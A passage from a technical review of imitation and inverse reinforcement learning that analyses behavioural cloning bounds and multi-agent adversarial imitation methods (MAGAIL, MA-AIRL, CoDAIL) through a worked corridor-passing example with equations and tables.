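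where $R$ is the largest possible total reward in an episode. The episode's length doesn't appear separately. With up to 1 reward per step, $R = T$ and the loss grows linearly, not quadratically.

The proof uses whole trajectories. A learner and a deterministic expert behave identically until they first disagree, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. The learner's loss in expected return is at most $R$ times this probability, which log loss controls directly. In the driving example, a demonstration shows the right action at all 1,000 steps. A policy that swerved on average once in 200 steps would have less than a 1% chance of producing that record, so log loss would be much lower for a steadier policy.

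This does not contradict the $|\mathcal S|T^2/N$ lower bound, which allows the expert to follow a different rule at every step. The logarithm of the number of policies then grows with $T$, which restores the second factor of $T$. Foster and colleagues point out that almost all practical systems use the same parameters at every step. With a shared rule, the cloning bound in the first row of the table falls from 100 to around 1, although the matching bounds do not use this assumption. In experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, they found that cloning's normalised loss did not grow with the horizon.

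Experts with stochastic policies are harder to clone. For general policy classes, the error falls only as $1/\sqrt N$, and when there are rewards at every step, it can take on the order of $T^2$ demonstrations to learn anything useful. Foster and colleagues prove that letting the learner query the expert doesn't remove this limit in general.

Adversarial imitation can still need fewer demonstrations if the reward is simpler than the policy. For stochastic experts, the cloning bound depends on $\log|\Pi|$, whereas MB-AIL's depends on $\log|\mathcal R|$. For example, a maze with 400 cells, four moves per cell and an unknown goal cell has 400 possible rewards, so $\log|\mathcal R| \approx 6$, but $4^{400}$ deterministic policies, so $\log|\Pi| \approx 555$. The adversarial learner gets the remaining information by exploring the maze. A cloner that already had a map could consider only 400 policies,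 one for each possible goal, so the saving comes from knowing the environment rather than from the classifier.

### Experts the learner cannot represent

Foster and colleagues' main results assume that some policy in the learner's class matches the expert exactly. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a problem misspecified when no policy in the policy class, or no policy that is optimal for a reward in the reward class, reproduces the expert's distribution of trajectories. Zhou and colleagues report that this paper achieves a $1/N$ rate for inverse reinforcement learning with linear rewards, even under misspecification. The rate applies to the gap between the learner and the best available imitation, which may itself be poor.

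Espinosa-Dice and colleagues give practical reasons to expect misspecification. A human driver notices hand gestures that a car's sensors miss, and a humanoid robot may be unable to jump like the person it copies. Such a learner has to make some mistakes, and it can find out which ones are serious only through interaction. A robot trained by behavioural cloning might imitate the run-up to a dunk perfectly and then miss the rim, when it could have made a layup.

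Their algorithm, GUITAR, starts practice episodes from states in the demonstrations, which saves the learner from having to find those states by exploration. With unlimited expert data, its loss after $n$ rounds is at most

$$T\epsilon_\Pi + T^2\epsilon + T\sqrt{\frac{\log|\mathcal R|}{n}}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the error of the reinforcement learning step, which more computation can reduce. The term $\epsilon_\Pi$ measures how far the learner's policies fall short of the best one-step improvement in the expert's states, for the worst reward in the class. It can be as large as $T$, so the misspecification loss is linear in the horizon only if $\epsilon_\Pi$ stays bounded. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues say that all offline methods suffer from compounding errors. That claim is too strong when the learner can represent the expert, but misspecification is a good reason to prefer interaction.

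It doesn't make the problem easy, though. They cite a lower bound showing that, without further structure, finding a good policy can take a number of queries exponential in $T$, even when the learner can ask for the expert's value of any action. Starting from the expert's states can also waste effort if the learner can never reach them. In that case, they recommend starting practice from states in other recordings, such as clumsier demonstrations by a robot of the same build. All of this requires a simulator that can start an episode in any recorded state, which GAIL does not need.

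## How is the method extended to several experts and several learners?

In a single-agent problem, a reward and an entropy bonus together determine one optimal policy, and the equivalence proof relied on this. In a game, giving every player a reward doesn't determine what any of them should do, because that also depends on the other players' policies. Both people in the corridor get 1 for passing each other, but always stepping right is the best policy if the other person always steps right and the worst if the other person always steps left.

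A single agent that chooses everyone's actions can't stand in for players with conflicting goals, such as a striker and a goalkeeper, because it has only one reward. The players also have to choose independently, so the set of occupancy measures they can produce is no longer convex. For example, averaging the occupancy measures of "both always step right" and "both always step left" gives one that the single agent could produce but no pair of independent policies could. The minimax step of the proof needs a convex set.

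Song, Ren and colleagues (2018) took a different route to MAGAIL in *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They start from recordings of several experts playing together, train one learner for each expert, and assume that the experts are unavailable after the recordings are made. They define what it means for several policies to be optimal together, then look for rewards that would make the experts' policies optimal in that sense.

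### Nash equilibrium as an optimisation problem

Let $v_i(s)$ be a proposed value of state $s$ for player $i$, and write $-i$ for everyone except $i$. If the others follow $\pi_{-i}$, the action $a_i$ is worth

$$q_i(s,a_i) = \mathbb{E}_{a_{-i} \sim \pi_{-i}}\left[r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v_i(s')\right],$$

where $a$ is the joint action. The optimisation problem is

$$\min_{\pi,\,v}\; \sum_i \sum_s \left(v_i(s) - \sum_{a_i} \pi_i(a_i \mid s)\, q_i(s,a_i)\right) \quad\text{subject to}\quad v_i(s) \ge q_i(s,a_i) \text{ for all } i, s, a_i.$$

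The constraints require that no action be worth more than the proposed value of the state. When they hold, every term of the objective is at least zero, and a term is zero only if the player uses only the best actions. In *A Study of Gradient Descent Schemes for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Prasad and Bhatnagar (2015) credit the resulting theorem to Filar and Vrieze: a set of policies is a Nash equilibrium if and only if some $v$ satisfies the constraints and brings the objective to zero.

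If one person in the corridor always steps right and the other always steps left, both have a return of 0. With $v_i = 0$ the objective is zero, but the constraints fail because switching sides would be worth 1. Raising both values to 1 satisfies the constraints. Switching is then worth 1 and carrying on is worth 0.9, so the objective is 0.1 per person, or 0.2 in total. By a companion theorem, no player can gain more than the objective divided by $1-\gamma$ by deviating alone. The limit here is 2, and the true gain is 1.

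The objective was zero in the first case because it is zero for any policies when $v$ is their own value function, which we write $\hat v$. Once we substitute $\hat v$, the objective is always zero, so only the constraints distinguish an equilibrium from other policies.

Solving the problem directly is hard even when the rewards are known. Prasad and Bhatnagar's example of two agents exploring a 4-by-4 grid has 9,632 variables and 16,676 inequality constraints, and the feasible region is not convex. Song and colleagues use the problem only to define its inverse.

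### From constraints to performance differences

Each constraint above compares $\hat v_i(s)$ with the result of deviating for one step. Song and colleagues replace it with a comparison over $t+1$ steps. Let $\tau_i$ be a sequence of states and of player $i$'s own actions, and let $Q_i^{(t)}(\tau_i)$ be the return from following that sequence and then going back to $\pi_i$, while the others keep to $\pi_{-i}$. The new constraints are

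$$\hat v_i(s_0) \ge Q_i^{(t)}(\tau_i).$$

If no one-step deviation from the policy helps, a chain of them can't help either. The converse also holds, because a one-step deviation is a special case of a longer one.

Taken literally, though, these constraints are too strict, because $\tau_i$ fixes the states as well as the actions. In the corridor's coin-tossing equilibrium, each person's value is 0.909. Along a sequence in which the first step succeeds, the return is 1, although neither person could have guaranteed that success. The equivalence holds if one compares whole plans of action and averages over the states that chance and the other players produce. The next step of the argument takes this average, so the error is harmless.

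Putting the constraints into a Lagrangian gives each of them a multiplier $\lambda(\tau_i) \ge 0$:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \sum_i \sum_{\tau_i} \lambda(\tau_i)\left[Q_i^{(t)}(\tau_i) - \hat v_i(s_0)\right]$$

The usual procedure would be to maximise over the multipliers. Song and colleagues instead choose them. Let $\pi^*$ be the policies under test and $\pi$ any other set of policies. They set $\lambda(\tau_i)$ to the probability of $\tau_i$ when player $i$ follows $\pi_i$ and everyone else follows $\pi^*_{-i}$. The weighted sum of the $Q$ terms is then player $i$'s expected return from using $\pi_i$ for $t+1$ steps and $\pi^*_i$ afterwards. As $t$ grows, discounting makes the later part negligible, and

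$$L \;\to\; \sum_i \left[V_i(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}) - V_i(\pi^*)\right].$$

Every term is a single-player performance difference, which replaces one player's policy and keeps the others fixed. If $\pi^*$ has both people stepping right and $\pi$ has both tossing coins, each term is $0.909 - 1$ and the sum is $-0.182$. If $\pi^*$ instead has the two people blocking each other and $\pi$ has each of them switch sides, each term is $+1$ and the sum is 2, even though they would still block each other if both switched at once.

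Song and colleagues say that fixing the multipliers relaxes the original problem. But maximising over $\pi$ recovers the full equilibrium condition. The terms don't interact, so the maximum is the sum of the most that each player could gain by deviating alone, which is zero exactly when $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium. In the conference version of their paper, they add that one can regard the other players' policies as part of the environment.

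### The theorem

With the experts' policies $\pi_E$ in the place of $\pi^*$, the inference problem is

$$\tilde r \in \arg\max_r\; \left[\sum_i V_i(\pi_E) - \max_\pi \sum_i \left(V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{E,-i}) + \beta H_i(\pi_i)\right) - \psi(-r)\right].$$

Here $\beta$ is the entropy weight, and $H_i(\pi_i)$ is the causal entropy of player $i$'s policy when the others are experts. The regulariser applies to the cost $-r$, so the signs match those in GAIL. Ignoring the entropy and the regulariser, the problem is to find rewards under which the experts have the least to gain from deviating alone. With one player and $\beta = 1$, the full problem is Ho and Ermon's inference stage.

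The forward stage, which replaces reinforcement learning, returns the Nash equilibrium under $\tilde r$ that has the highest causal entropy. Song and colleagues' theorem is that inference followed by this forward stage gives

$$\arg\min_\pi\; \sum_i \left[\psi_i^*\left(\rho_{\pi_i,\,E_{-i}} - \rho_E\right) - \beta H_i(\pi_i)\right],$$

where $\rho_{\pi_i,\,E_{-i}}$ is the occupancy measure that results when learner $i$ plays alongside the other experts. The theorem assumes that the regulariser is a sum $\sum_i \psi_i$ of convex penalties, one for each player's reward, and that the inferred rewards have a unique equilibrium. The text leading up to it also requires each expert's policy to be the only best response to the other experts.

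Each learner's goal is to take one expert's place without changing how often the group visits each state and joint action. The proof holds the other experts fixed, so player $i$ faces an ordinary Markov decision process. Because the penalty is separable, the inference problem splits into one problem per player, and Ho and Ermon's theorem applies to each.

### How much the assumptions carry

Separability excludes prior knowledge that links the players' rewards, such as "both have the same reward" or "one player's gain is the other's loss".

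The theorem's uniqueness assumption requires the game itself to have a single equilibrium, because using entropy to choose among several can select the wrong one. Suppose the experts always step right and the regulariser allows only the corridor's true reward. That reward has three equilibria, and the forward stage chooses the one with the most entropy. The learners would then toss coins and get 0.909 each, while the experts get 1. A different inferred reward could satisfy the assumption. If stepping right earned 1 whatever the other person did, both players stepping right would be the only equilibrium.

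A NIPS reviewer of *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) raised the same difficulty, that a game between self-interested players may have several equilibria and learners may jump between them. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes later work that makes the equilibrium unique by adding entropy to the game itself.

The last step of the proof is the weakest. It treats the solutions of the separate single-player problems as an equilibrium. But each solution is a best response to the other *experts*, and the solutions are best responses to one another only if every learner ends up with exactly its expert's policy. The proof assumes this, although a regulariser or an entropy bonus can prevent it. For example, with the corridor's true reward and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy with the highest return plus entropy bonus steps right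 only 65% of the time beside someone who always steps right, because a failed attempt reduces the return only slightly compared with the bonus. Two people who both behave like this are not in equilibrium, since either would do better by always stepping right. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), two of whom had worked on MAGAIL, make the general point in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Nash equilibrium doesn't fit with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, because players in a Nash equilibrium never take a suboptimal action.

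For these reasons, the theorem is better as a motivation for the objective than as a guarantee about inferred rewards. The objective makes sense even without the theorem, since it is reasonable to want a copy of one expert to fit in among the others.

### Replacing the expert partners

Estimating $\rho_{\pi_i,\,E_{-i}}$ would require running learner $i$ in the environment with the other experts present and reacting. Recordings can't replace those experts, because they only contain what the experts did in response to each other. Once the learner does something its expert didn't do, the game can reach a state for which there is no record of the other experts' behaviour.

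One remedy is to clone the other experts first and then train each learner with GAIL among the clones. Song and colleagues used this as a baseline, which did worse than MAGAIL on their cooperative tasks. MAGAIL runs all the learners together and compares their joint behaviour with the recordings. In the objective, it replaces $\rho_{\pi_i,\,E_{-i}}$ with $\rho_\pi$, the occupancy measure of all the learners.

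Song and colleagues justify the replacement with a proposition. If $\beta = 0$ and every player has GAIL's regulariser, the original objective and the substitute have the same minimiser, the experts' policies. This is because the Jensen-Shannon divergence is zero only when its two arguments are equal, and if every learner copies its expert exactly, playing alongside the other learners is the same as playing alongside the experts. But an exact match fixes the policies only in states that the experts visit. In *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024) prove that the learners' behaviour in other states can leave players with a large incentive to deviate.

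The entropy bonus must be dropped because the two objectives would measure a learner's entropy with different partners. In the corridor, a learner who steps right 90% of the time has a discounted entropy of 0.357 when paired with an expert who always steps right, but 0.388 when paired with another learner like itself, because the encounter lasts longer. With a positive $\beta$, the best policy does not match the expert exactly, so the two objectives can have different minimisers.

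When the learners don't match the experts exactly, the objectives differ even without entropy. The table gives the best possible classifier score in the corridor, where the experts always step right and the classifier's input includes both people's actions. A lower score means a closer match. As with finished episodes earlier, people who have passed each other move to an absorbing state.

| Chance that a learner steps right | One learner beside an expert | Two such learners together |
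|---|---|---|
| 1 | −13.86 | −13.86 |
| 0.9 | −13.79 | −13.70 |
| 0.5 | −13.21 | −12.79 |
| 0.1 | −9.83 | −12.41 |
| 0 | 0 | −12.48 |

When a learner is paired with an expert, stepping right more often always improves the score, but this isn't true when two learners are paired. If both always step left, a small move towards the right makes the score worse, raising it from −12.48 to −12.41, because the learners start to block each other before they have produced many of the experts' right-right pairs. Gradient steps on this score would therefore keep both learners stepping left. This can't happen in the first column, because a learner with fixed partners has a convex matching problem.

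Two learners who always step left pass each other on the first attempt, so they get the same return as the experts. But either of them, if paired with an expert, would block the expert forever. This outcome is the worst possible under the theorem's objective, yet it scores fairly close to a perfect copy under the substitute.

The proposition therefore justifies the substitute only at its global minimum. It doesn't imply that lowering the substitute lowers the original objective, that a near-minimum of one is a near-minimum of the other, or that training will reach the minimum. Each learner's matching problem also keeps changing during training under the substitute, because its partners are still learning, whereas its partners in the original objective are fixed experts.

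The substitute does have a justification that doesn't depend on the theorem. Each player's return is the inner product of the joint occupancy measure with that player's rewards, so if the learners' joint measure is close to the experts', every player's return is close too, provided that everyone follows the learned policies. This guarantee is arguably more relevant for a team of robots that will only work with each other, but the theorem's original objective is closer to what we want for a self-driving car that has to join human drivers.

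### Three discriminators

In its general form, MAGAIL gives each player a discriminator $D_i$ and solves

$$\min_\pi \max_{D_1,\dots,D_N}\; \sum_i \left(\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log D_i(s,a_i)\right] + \mathbb{E}_E\left[\log\left(1 - D_i(s,a_i)\right)\right]\right).$$

The training loop is the same as GAIL's, except that all the learners play together and each learner $i$ has its own discriminator $D_i$, with $\log D_i$ as the learner's cost. Song and colleagues propose three designs, which differ in what they assume about the players' rewards. In practice each player may have only a partial observation $o_i$ of the state.

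| Design | Input to the discriminator | Assumption about rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Centralised | Everyone's observations and actions | All players have the same reward |
| Decentralised | One player's observation and action, with a separate discriminator for each player | No relation between players' rewards, but each depends only on that player's observation and action |
| Zero-sum | Both players' observations and actions | One player's reward is minus the other's |

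The centralised design amounts to GAIL with a joint policy, except that the players still act independently. Its single discriminator can detect poor coordination, such as when two people each choose sides with the right frequencies but don't coordinate their choices. Every player receives the same cost, so one learner's mistake raises the cost for all of them, and in a large team it may take many samples to find out whose mistake it was.

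The shared-reward assumption affects training more than it affects the target. If the learners match the experts' joint occupancy measure exactly, every player gets its expert's return whatever the true rewards are, even in a competitive game. Until then, however, a centralised discriminator gives a predator and its prey the same reward for how closely their joint behaviour resembles the experts' chase, so neither learns from its own success or failure. Song and colleagues found that their other two designs often did better than the centralised one in competitive tasks.

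The zero-sum design uses a property of equilibria. If the experts are in equilibrium and the players' rewards are opposite, player 1's expected return satisfies

$$V_1(\pi_1, \pi_{E,2}) \le V_1(\pi_E) \le V_1(\pi_{E,1}, \pi_2).$$

Replacing expert 2 with anyone else can only help player 1, and replacing expert 1 can only hurt. The discriminator therefore learns a reward for player 1 that is high when expert 1 meets learner 2 and low when learner 1 meets expert 2. (The paper names the second pairing as learner 2 and expert 1, which repeats the first and must be a misprint.)

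This design has two problems. The inequality concerns actual games between a learner and an expert, which are unavailable for the same reason as before, so Song and colleagues pair recorded expert trajectories with learner trajectories and give each pair to the discriminator. The expert in a pair is reacting to the opponent in the recording, so the pair may combine an expert fleeing a predator on its left with a learner approaching from the right.

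The inequality also need not be strict. In matching pennies, two people each show one side of a coin, and the first wins if the sides match. At equilibrium both choose at random. Against a random expert, every opponent has an expected return of zero, including one who always shows heads, so a discriminator that uses the true reward cannot distinguish that learner from the expert.

### What a player's own discriminator leaves out

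In the derivation, each reward $r_i(s,a)$ can depend on the joint action, but the decentralised discriminator receives only $(s,a_i)$. It can't represent the corridor's true reward, because whether stepping right is rewarded depends on what the other person does in the same step.

The learners may still be able to copy the experts. If the observation contains the whole state, the table $\rho_E(s,a_i)$ determines player $i$'s policy in every state the experts visit, as it did for a single agent. If the experts also choose their actions independently given the state, learners that match the separate tables exactly also match the experts' joint occupancy measure. If the experts coordinate through a signal that the state doesn't include, this coordination is lost, because the separate tables don't record which actions were taken together.

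Leaving out the other player's action can even help. In the earlier example, both learners step left while the experts step right. A discriminator with joint inputs gives a low cost to the right-right pair, which neither learner can produce alone, but a learner's own discriminator gives a low cost to stepping right whatever the other player does. When both learners raise their chance of stepping right from 0 to 0.1, each learner's own score improves from −12.48 to −12.72, so this trap disappears.

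That advantage depends on the experts having a fixed habit. When the right action depends on what a partner is doing at that moment, a cost based on one player's action alone averages over the partner's choices, and that average can mislead while the partner is still learning. Yu and colleagues use the joint action in their derivation, but in their listed algorithm each player's discriminator receives $(s, a_i, s')$, which includes only the player's own action. The next state $s'$ supplies part of the missing information. In the corridor, it shows whether the two people got past each other, which is all the true reward depends on.

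## Which equilibrium are the experts playing, and what if their actions are correlated?

Song and colleagues assumed that the inferred rewards have a single equilibrium and that the players act independently given the state. But real experts often coordinate through something a recording leaves out. For example, pilots talk over a radio and drivers obey a traffic light. If the radio or the light is missing from the recording, their actions are correlated for no visible reason.

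Suppose the two people in the corridor get only one attempt. Each steps left or right, and both get 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. The experts follow a shared signal that sends both left half the time and both right half the time, so they always choose the same side.

Each expert goes left half the time and right half the time. Two learners that each choose at random, independently of the other, match both experts' splits exactly, so each learner's own discriminator outputs one half everywhere and provides no training signal. But these learners agree only half the time, so their return is 0.5 instead of 1. Adding the next state to the discriminator's input helped in the original corridor, but it doesn't help here because the encounter ends whether or not the learners agree.

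A discriminator that receives both actions can detect the fault, because the experts never choose opposite sides. But no pair of independent policies can reproduce the experts' joint action distribution. The table below gives the best possible classifier's scores. A lower score means a closer match to the experts, and a perfect match scores $-\log 4 = -1.39$.

| Policies | Chance of agreeing | Score on one player's actions | Score on joint actions |
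|---|---|---|---|
| Shared signal (the experts) | 1 | −1.39 | −1.39 |
| Private coin tosses | 0.5 | −1.39 | −0.95 |
| Both always go left | 1 | −0.95 | −0.95 |

Two learners who each toss a private coin get the same joint score as two who always go left, and no independent pair does better. Small changes to either pair of policies make the score worse, so training could settle on either one. The joint discriminator therefore does not favour the pair that always agrees. Separate discriminators are worse still, since they would push learners who always go left towards tossing coins.

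The problem disappears if the state includes the signal. Each expert then takes one fixed action for each signal, so a learner's own discriminator can detect when the learner tosses a private coin instead. The experts' actions are now independent given the state, so learners that match the separate tables also match the joint one, as in the previous section.

If nobody recorded the signal, we can learn a joint policy and supply a new signal. In Tang and colleagues' set-up, the learner is a mediator, such as a route-planning app, that draws a joint action from a policy $\sigma(a \mid s)$ and privately tells each player their part of it. As long as the players obey, matching the joint table is again a single-agent problem.

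### Correlated equilibrium

Players may prefer not to obey. A deviation $\phi_i$ is a rule that replaces player $i$'s recommended action with another, depending on the state and the recommendation. The mediator's policy is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player and every deviation,

$$V_i(\phi_i \circ \sigma) \le V_i(\sigma),$$

where $\phi_i \circ \sigma$ means that player $i$ applies the rule while everyone else obeys. The corridor signal satisfies this. Someone told to go left knows that the other person was told the same, so going right would turn a certain 1 into a certain 0. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the recommendations are independent given the state.

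Experts can reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013) point out in *Computational Rationalization* that players in a repeated game can separately run simple learning rules that converge to correlated behaviour.

Waugh and his co-authors wanted to predict such behaviour without knowing the rewards. They mainly studied one-step games in which each player's reward is a weighted sum of known features of the outcome, with unknown weights $w$. For a group of drivers, the features might be travel time and distance. For a deviation $f$, let $r_f(\sigma)$ be the average change in the deviating player's features. The player gains $w \cdot r_f(\sigma)$, and the regret of $\sigma$ is the largest such gain over all players and deviations.

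They require the predicted joint strategy $\hat\sigma$ to have no more regret than the observed $\sigma$, whatever the weights. This extends Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching feature totals so that the weights don't matter. It looks like infinitely many constraints, but it is equivalent to a finite set. For every deviation $f$ there must be probabilities $\eta_f(g)$ such that

$$r_f(\hat\sigma) = \sum_g \eta_f(g)\, r_g(\sigma).$$

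If $r_f(\hat\sigma)$ lies in the convex hull of the observed vectors for every $f$, then the gain from $f$ under the prediction is an average of gains under the observed behaviour, so it can't exceed the largest of them. If $r_f(\hat\sigma)$ lies outside the hull for some $f$, a hyperplane separates it from the hull, and the hyperplane's normal vector gives weights under which the prediction has more regret than the observed behaviour. The constraints are linear, so the permitted predictions form a polytope, and the method picks the prediction in it with the highest entropy.

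If the observed behaviour is a correlated equilibrium to within $\varepsilon$ under the true rewards, so is the prediction. For two-player games whose rewards sum to a constant, Waugh and colleagues prove a similar result for Nash equilibria, with an error of $2\varepsilon$. The method uses the data only through the vectors $r_f(\sigma)$, so it doesn't have to estimate the probability of every joint action, the number of which grows exponentially with the number of players.

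However, low regret doesn't imply a high return. In the corridor, let the only feature be 1 if the two people choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Under the experts' signal, obeying changes the feature's average by 0, disobeying one recommendation changes it by −0.5, and disobeying both changes it by −1. If both people toss private coins, every deviation changes it by 0, which is within the permitted range. Private coin tossing has the highest entropy of any joint strategy, so the method predicts it. The prediction is an equilibrium, but its return is half the experts'.

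Waugh and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints do not favor any correlated equilibrium over another. They suggest also requiring the prediction to match each player's expected features. With that requirement, the two people in the corridor must always agree, and the most random way to do so is to split evenly between the two ways of agreeing, as the experts do.

### Experts who make mistakes

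Yu and colleagues' method, MA-AIRL, assumes that the experts respond to one another imperfectly. In a one-step game, their equilibrium is defined by a process in which players take turns revising their actions, each knowing the others' current actions. Player $i$ switches to action $a_i$ with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda r_i(a_i, a_{-i})}$, where $\lambda$ measures how rational the players are. The revisions settle into a unique long-run distribution over joint actions, called the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. For a Markov game, Yu and colleagues build this equilibrium backwards from the last step, replacing the reward with expected future return plus an entropy bonus.

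In the corridor's long-run distribution, the two people agree 73% of the time with $\lambda = 1$ and 99% of the time with $\lambda = 5$. Their actions are correlated even though there is no signal, because each person responds to the other's actual choice. In the older quantal response equilibrium, each player responds noisily to the others' action probabilities and acts independently. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) covers both ideas as ways to account for experts who make errors.

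Yu and colleagues assume that the demonstrations come from a unique equilibrium of this type and look for the rewards that make them most likely. The joint distribution has no closed form, so they maximise the pseudolikelihood, which multiplies together each player's probability of acting as they did, given everyone else's actions:

$$\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_E\left[\sum_i \log \pi_i(a_i \mid a_{-i}, s)\right]$$

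As the number of demonstrations grows, the corresponding equations provably have a solution that approaches the maximiser of the true likelihood. With $\lambda = 1$, if experts agreed 73% of the time, the estimated extra reward from agreeing would be $\log(0.73/0.27) \approx 1$, which is correct.

The practical algorithm approximates this objective with one discriminator per player:

$$D_i = \frac{q_i(a_i \mid s)}{e^{f_i} + q_i(a_i \mid s)}, \qquad f_i = g_i(s,a) + \gamma h_i(s') - h_i(s)$$

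Here $q_i$ is the learner's policy, $g_i$ is the estimated reward, and $h_i$ accounts for reward adjustments like those in the first section. The learner maximises $\log(1-D_i) - \log D_i$, which equals $f_i - \log q_i$. GAIL's cost function becomes uninformative once the learner matches the expert, but $f_i$ can still provide an estimate of the reward because the discriminator's formula includes the policy separately.

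The derivation describes players whose actions depend on one another's, but the algorithm trains learners who act independently, because $q_i$ depends only on the state. The consistency theorem therefore applies to the estimated rewards under an ideal optimisation, but doesn't guarantee that the learned policies reproduce the experts' coordination.

In the original experiments, MA-AIRL scored −47.5 on a task where three agents have to cover three landmarks, against −52.8 for MAGAIL and −43.2 for the experts. In a competitive game, its learned rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for MAGAIL. MA-AIRL did much worse in a later comparison by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Agent Interactions Modeling with Correlated Policies*. On a predator-prey task, its total reward differed from the demonstrators' by 280 on average, compared with 16 for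 MAGAIL and 101 for random actions.

### Guessing what the others will do

Liu and colleagues criticise MAGAIL and MA-AIRL for assuming independent policies. Their method, CoDAIL, starts from the identity

$$\pi(a_i, a_{-i} \mid s) = \pi_i(a_i \mid s, a_{-i})\; \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s),$$

which holds for any joint policy. Since the players move simultaneously, learner $i$ can't know $a_{-i}$ when it chooses. CoDAIL gives each learner a model of the other players, trained by supervised learning to predict their actions from the state. The learner draws a guess from this model and then chooses its own action as if the guess were correct. Its discriminator compares the experts' joint actions with pairs made up of the learner's action and its guess.

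Having each learner predict the other's action doesn't recover the missing coordination. Suppose each learner in the corridor correctly predicts that the other goes left half the time, independently samples a guess from that prediction, and steps to the side it guessed. The learners still agree only half the time. But the discriminator receives each learner's action paired with its own guess, and these always match. Half the pairs are left-left and half are right-right, just like the experts' pairs, so the discriminator outputs one half and training stops. Replacing the guess with the other learner's real action would reveal the fault.

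CoDAIL's objective, like MAGAIL's theorem, starts with each learner playing beside the other experts. Liu and colleagues observe that learners can replace those experts if each sample is weighted by the ratio of the two occupancy measures. Because the ratios are hard to estimate, they set them all to 1, which gives the same substitute that MAGAIL uses.

Their guarantee concerns an approximate Nash equilibrium. Under the inferred rewards, no expert can gain more than

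$$\varepsilon = \lambda \max_{\pi_i} \left|H(\pi_i) - H(\pi_{E,i})\right|$$

by deviating alone, where $\lambda$ is now the entropy weight. This is because each expert's policy maximises return plus $\lambda$ times entropy, so a deviation can gain return only by giving up at least as much entropy bonus. The bound describes the experts, and it doesn't limit how much anyone could gain by deviating from the learned policies.

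CoDAIL came closest to the demonstrators' rewards on all four tasks that Liu and colleagues tried. In a game where one agent tries to keep another away from a target, its total reward differed from the demonstrators' by 0.27, compared with 1.96 for MAGAIL. But Liu and colleagues had trained the demonstrators with the same combination of opponent models and conditional policies. Like a CoDAIL agent, each demonstrator presumably acted on its own guess about what the others would do, which would make their actions independent given the state. The results suggest that CoDAIL is good at copying agents built like itself, but they don't test whether it can copy experts who share a hidden signal. A version with joint-action discriminators but no opponent models performed about as well as MAGAIL, so giving the discriminators the other agents' actions made little difference in these tasks.

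### Searching for the rewards directly

Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning*, first consider the case where the experts' policies are known and only the rewards are missing. They look for reward parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \max_\pi\; \sum_i \left[V_i(\pi_i, \pi_{E,-i};\theta) - V_i(\pi_E;\theta)\right].$$

This is the sum of performance differences from MAGAIL's derivation. Its maximum over $\pi$ is zero exactly when the experts are in a Nash equilibrium. The approach extends to correlated equilibria.

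Computing a Nash equilibrium is hard in general, but this inverse problem can be easy because the experts' policies stay fixed. If the gain from every deviation is convex in $\theta$, as it is when the rewards are weighted sums of features, the set of solutions is convex, even in games like the corridor where the set of equilibria isn't. In one-step games with smooth, concave rewards and exact gradients, alternating gradient steps get within $\varepsilon$ of a solution in about $1/\varepsilon^2$ iterations. The corresponding bound for Markov games, where the gradients come from simulated play, is of order $1/\varepsilon^{10}$, which is polynomial but amounts to ten billion iterations at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, ignoring constants.

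The algorithm for Markov games needs a differentiable simulator. It also has to simulate deviations against the experts' policies, which MAGAIL assumes are unavailable. When only recordings exist, Goktas and colleagues search for rewards and a matching equilibrium together, penalizing differences between simulated and recorded observations. The search requires finding a Nash equilibrium, and they guarantee only that it reaches a stationary point.

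The penalty can also miss important differences. It is the expected squared distance between a simulated observation and an independently drawn recorded one. If the observation consists of the two people's sides in the corridor, coded as 0 and 1, the penalty equals 1 whatever the learners do. It would help if the observation also included whether the two people agreed.

### Why the rewards stay ambiguous

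As with a single agent, a reward of zero everywhere explains any behaviour. Goktas and colleagues restrict the possible rewards for this reason, but they note that one still can't identify the true parameters unless each equilibrium corresponds to exactly one parameter setting. Suppose agreeing in the corridor earns an unknown reward $\theta$ between −1 and 1. If the experts always step right, any $\theta \ge 0$ explains their behaviour. If they toss private coins, neither side is better, so every $\theta$ explains their behaviour, including −1, which would mean they want to block each other.

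*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example with two hunters, who can catch a stag together or a hare alone. If both hunt the stag, an observer learns only that neither would do better by switching to the hare while the other hunts the stag. The rewards when the other hunter hunts the hare could be anything. Some rewards consistent with the observation make the stag the best choice whatever the other hunter does, which removes the original game's second equilibrium, where both hunt hares. Others create equilibria that the original game didn't have. Unlike a single agent's optimal policies, which all have the same return, equilibria can have different returns, so the wrong rewards can lead to very inaccurate predictions in a new environment. One could require the rewards to preserve every equilibrium of the original game, but that requires knowing all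 of them, and finding even one can be intractable.

Adding an entropy bonus with weight $\lambda$ narrows down the rewards, but not to a single answer. If player 1 follows $\mu$ and player 2 follows $\nu$, an equilibrium satisfies

$$\sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\, r_1(s,a,b) = \lambda \log \mu(a \mid s) + Z_a(s),$$

where $Z_a(s)$ depends on the values of the current and next states. The left side is player 1's average reward over player 2's actions. Player 1's policy has one probability for each of their own actions, while the reward has one entry for each combination of actions, so the policy can't determine every entry. There is an exception for zero-sum games in which the reward is the sum of one term for each player's action. There it is possible to recover the rewards up to a constant. The corridor isn't such a game, since its reward depends on whether the two actions agree.

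The paper also relies on an entropy bonus to make the equilibrium unique, which works only if the bonus is large enough. In the single-attempt corridor, private coin tossing is the only equilibrium when $\lambda$ is at least 0.5. At $\lambda = 0.2$ there are two more, one in which each person goes left 99.3% of the time and one in which each goes right 99.3% of the time.

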